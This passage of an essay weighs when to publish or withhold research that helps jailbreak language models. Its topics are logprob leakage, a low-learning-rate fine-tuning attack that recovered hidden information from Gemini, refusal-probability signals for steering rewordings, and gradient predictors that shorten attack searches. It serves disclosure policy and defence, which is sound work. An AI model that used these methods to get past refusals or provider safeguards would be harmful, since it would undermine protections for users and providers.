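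Even the remaining signal reveals some information about the model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single reply to work out the number format in which a model calculates its scores. The format is of little use for a jailbreak, but the result shows how hard it is to predict what can be learned from a few numbers.

### Losses from a fine-tuning service

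The fine-tuning attack on Gemini relied on the training losses that Google reported to customers. Training normally changes the model, so the losses stop describing the original. Labunets and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each change, so low that the model stayed almost the same and the losses still described the original. This let them recover much of the information that providers had hidden by restricting logprobs.

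The researchers reported the method to Google on 18 November 2024. About four and a half months later, in early April 2025, Google ruled out very small learning rates and required at least four examples in each training batch, so that customers could no longer match a reported loss to one input. The paper first appeared in January, so the method was public for at least two months before the fix.

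Google could hardly have relied on detecting the attackers. Labunets and colleagues report that the attack jobs looked the same as ordinary ones to the provider, and that scanning training data for harmful content may miss encoded text. But honest customers also adjust learning rates and batch sizes, and they need to see the loss to know whether training is working, so coarser settings make the service a little worse for all of them.

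### Which probabilities to show

Providers have since become more restrictive. Microsoft's Azure documentation lists logprobs and logit bias among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models don't support. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why newer models no longer returned logprobs when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Someone replied, without giving a reason, that this was "WAI" (working as intended) for the 3.X models.

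OpenAI's position is less clear. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that with reasoning off, several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 still returned the logprob of the sampled token. Requests for two or more alternatives often produced a server error, though one user later got 20 alternatives on GPT-5.4. These are customers' tests, and the errors may come from a bug rather than a policy.

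Companies may have restricted access to these signals for reasons other than defending against jailbreaks, such as protecting their weights or making it harder for rivals to train on their models' outputs. Logprobs are also less informative when a model has already reached an answer in its hidden reasoning.

Developers lose a useful signal when an API withholds logprobs. Google's guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* recommends using them to build auto-complete features and to check whether a model's answer is supported by the documents it was given. The check averages the logprobs of the answer's tokens, on the theory that a model is more confident when the documents support its answer.

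This check needs only the logprobs of tokens the model actually wrote. An attacker usually wants the probability of an answer the model didn't write, so showing only the chosen token's logprob would preserve the check while hiding most of what the attacker wants. It would still leak a little, because if the first word of a refusal falls from a probability of 0.99 to 0.70 after a rewording, the attacker knows the rewording is helping. Auto-complete is harder to support because it needs the alternative tokens, so a provider could offer those only to vetted customers.

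A raw gradient can let an outsider reconstruct a simple classifier, so providers have good reason to share gradients only with their own staff and auditors. A short explanation of a refusal is less risky, especially when the harmful phrase is obvious.

### Arguments over openness

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication can help either attackers or defenders more. The balance depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can find a fix and get people to adopt it. In ordinary software, a developer can often repair a flaw soon after learning about it, which favours disclosure. The paper warns against assuming that this is true of AI.

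Attackers could discover most findings about token influence themselves, so keeping them secret gains little. But disclosing them may not lead to a fix, because defenders can't simply patch the fact that some words affect a model more than others. Knowledge about a specific leak, such as logit bias, is a much better candidate for disclosure because the provider can close it.

The best argument for openness is that secrecy makes models look safer than they are. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send queries will miss problems they could find with weights, activations and gradients. For example, the jailbreak detector JBShield seemed secure until Derya and Sunar attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. An auditor limited to ready-made attacks could easily have approved it.

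However, this is an argument for giving access to auditors, not necessarily to everyone. Casper and colleagues themselves suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks, such as letting auditors work through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises. Publication also helps by reaching people no developer would have thought to invite. Derya and Sunar could test JBShield because its method was public and the model was open.

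Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) argue for caution in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, mainly because they worry that understanding how networks work could advance AI capabilities faster than safety. They recommend publishing low-risk work widely and showing riskier work to a few trusted people first. The same policy makes sense for work on attacks, since a team can publish withheld work later but can't undo publication.

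The harm from withholding a method grows with time. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone else discovers it, the chance that someone has done so is 14% after three months and 71% after two years. A short delay can give a provider time to act at little risk, but a long one makes it increasingly likely that only honest researchers lack the information. Carlini and colleagues make a similar argument for eventual disclosure. The flaw they found existed whether or not they reported it, and another team discovered it independently at about the same time.

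### Rules for disclosure and access

Researchers who test closed models without permission may lose their accounts or face legal threats. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a way to share reports with other companies whose models may have the same flaw. Sharing is especially important for jailbreaks, which often work on several companies' models.

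Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving confidential user data alone. A company can normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings for at most 30 business days, but it can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase a serious risk.

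Thirty business days is about six weeks, which is less than half of the 90 days that Carlini and colleagues allowed and less than a third of the time Google took to change its fine-tuning service. A short limit stops a company from suppressing a finding, but if a flaw took as long to fix as Google's did, researchers would have to either publish before the fix or agree to an exception.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. A new way of locating refusal triggers probably wouldn't count as such an incident, and the employee protections wouldn't cover an academic who discovered one.

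Companies also restrict access voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. A provider could do the same with logprobs or a token-level explainer. Limited access is easier to reverse than publication, but the company decides whom to trust and may prefer testers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

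### Announcing a weakness without the method

There is a recent example of partial disclosure in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them put nobody's data at immediate risk.

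By contrast, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government before the announcement. They also said that the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, and both moved their own switch to those standards up to the first half of 2027.

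A withheld method is hard for outsiders to check. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can verify a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A subtler speed-up may need a formal proof, and experts must then check that it proves the right statement. Without the method, the public has to rely on someone who has seen the evidence. In this case, The Record (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was valid.

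Secrecy is more attractive in the cryptographic case than in research on token influence. A replacement for the weak algorithms already exists, so people can act on the announcement without knowing the method. No comparable replacement exists for a language model that reacts strongly to certain words. The companies found the weaknesses with unreleased models, which probably makes the weaknesses hard for others to rediscover, whereas researchers can rebuild most token-influence methods from published work. If the weakness affects encryption, someone could also record messages now and read them later, so it could expose messages already sent, while a jailbreak works only on a model that is still running.

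So many organisations must replace their cryptography that only a public announcement can reach them all. A flaw in a closed model's API, however, usually needs action from one company, which a researcher can contact privately.

### A general explainer

It seems right to publish the research and code for an explainer that predicts token influence for many models, including some absent from its training data, because developers and auditors could use it to find unwanted behaviour. Whether to release its weights should depend on a test that runs the same attack against current closed models with the explainer's scores, with shuffled scores and with an ordinary language model's guesses. There is little reason to withhold the weights if the explainer cuts the number of queries per useful answer from 60 to 55, but if it cuts them from 500 to 20, vetted researchers should get access first.

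Existing explainers would probably pass this test. In Karvonen's experiments, a strong general model predicted the effects of edits about as well as models trained to predict themselves, so attackers already have a substitute. Retraining may also take little data. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own internal features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores with 0.8% of the training data. Withholding the weights of an explainer like this would only briefly delay anyone who has the target model.

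An explainer that also suggested working replacements for the tokens it identifies would call for more caution, because finding replacements takes up most of the search in many attacks. Its developers could run it as a hosted service before releasing it, which would let them limit queries and look for abuse, and would prevent attackers from screening prompts in private.

### A predictor for an open model

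Researchers can usually publish the fitted predictor for an open model along with its code. Anyone who can use a gradient predictor already has the model's weights, so they can compute exact gradients or fit their own predictor in minutes. Publishing also gives the model's developer and outside researchers a faster way to produce attacks for training.

Ciosek and colleagues didn't test whether attacks found with the predictor also work on closed models, which is the main thing to check. A large gain on closed models would justify telling the affected providers before publishing, as Zou and colleagues did with GCG.

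Other researchers can reproduce the results from the code and the success rates, so publishing a long list of suffixes that worked in the experiments mainly helps people who couldn't have run the search. The original researchers can instead send the list privately to developers, who can use it to test and train their models.

### A predictor for a closed model

A company that fits a gradient predictor to its own closed model should keep the predictor in-house or share it only with auditors. Outsiders couldn't use it directly, because it needs the model's hidden states as input. But its matrix has one column for every number in a hidden state, so the matrix's dimensions alone would normally reveal the model's width. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

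The decision is harder when an outsider wants to publish a predictor trained on a closed model's replies. This release could save attackers the most queries, since each of them would otherwise need thousands to train their own predictor. If the predictor's weights are public, attackers can skip that training and benefit from the first prediction.

The researcher should tell the provider, agree on a publication date (ninety days away is a reasonable starting point) and then publish the method, the accuracy and the number of queries used. The provider may be unable to remove the pattern the predictor has learned, but it can look for accounts that collect the kind of data the predictor learned from and check whether the predictor helps with real attacks. The predictor's weights and the recorded replies can stay private until the provider retires the model or an update makes the predictions unreliable.

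This works only if researchers can safely report what they find. Someone who has sent 25,000 probing queries looks much like an attacker, and a provider that suspends such accounts without offering a way to report findings will receive fewer reports.
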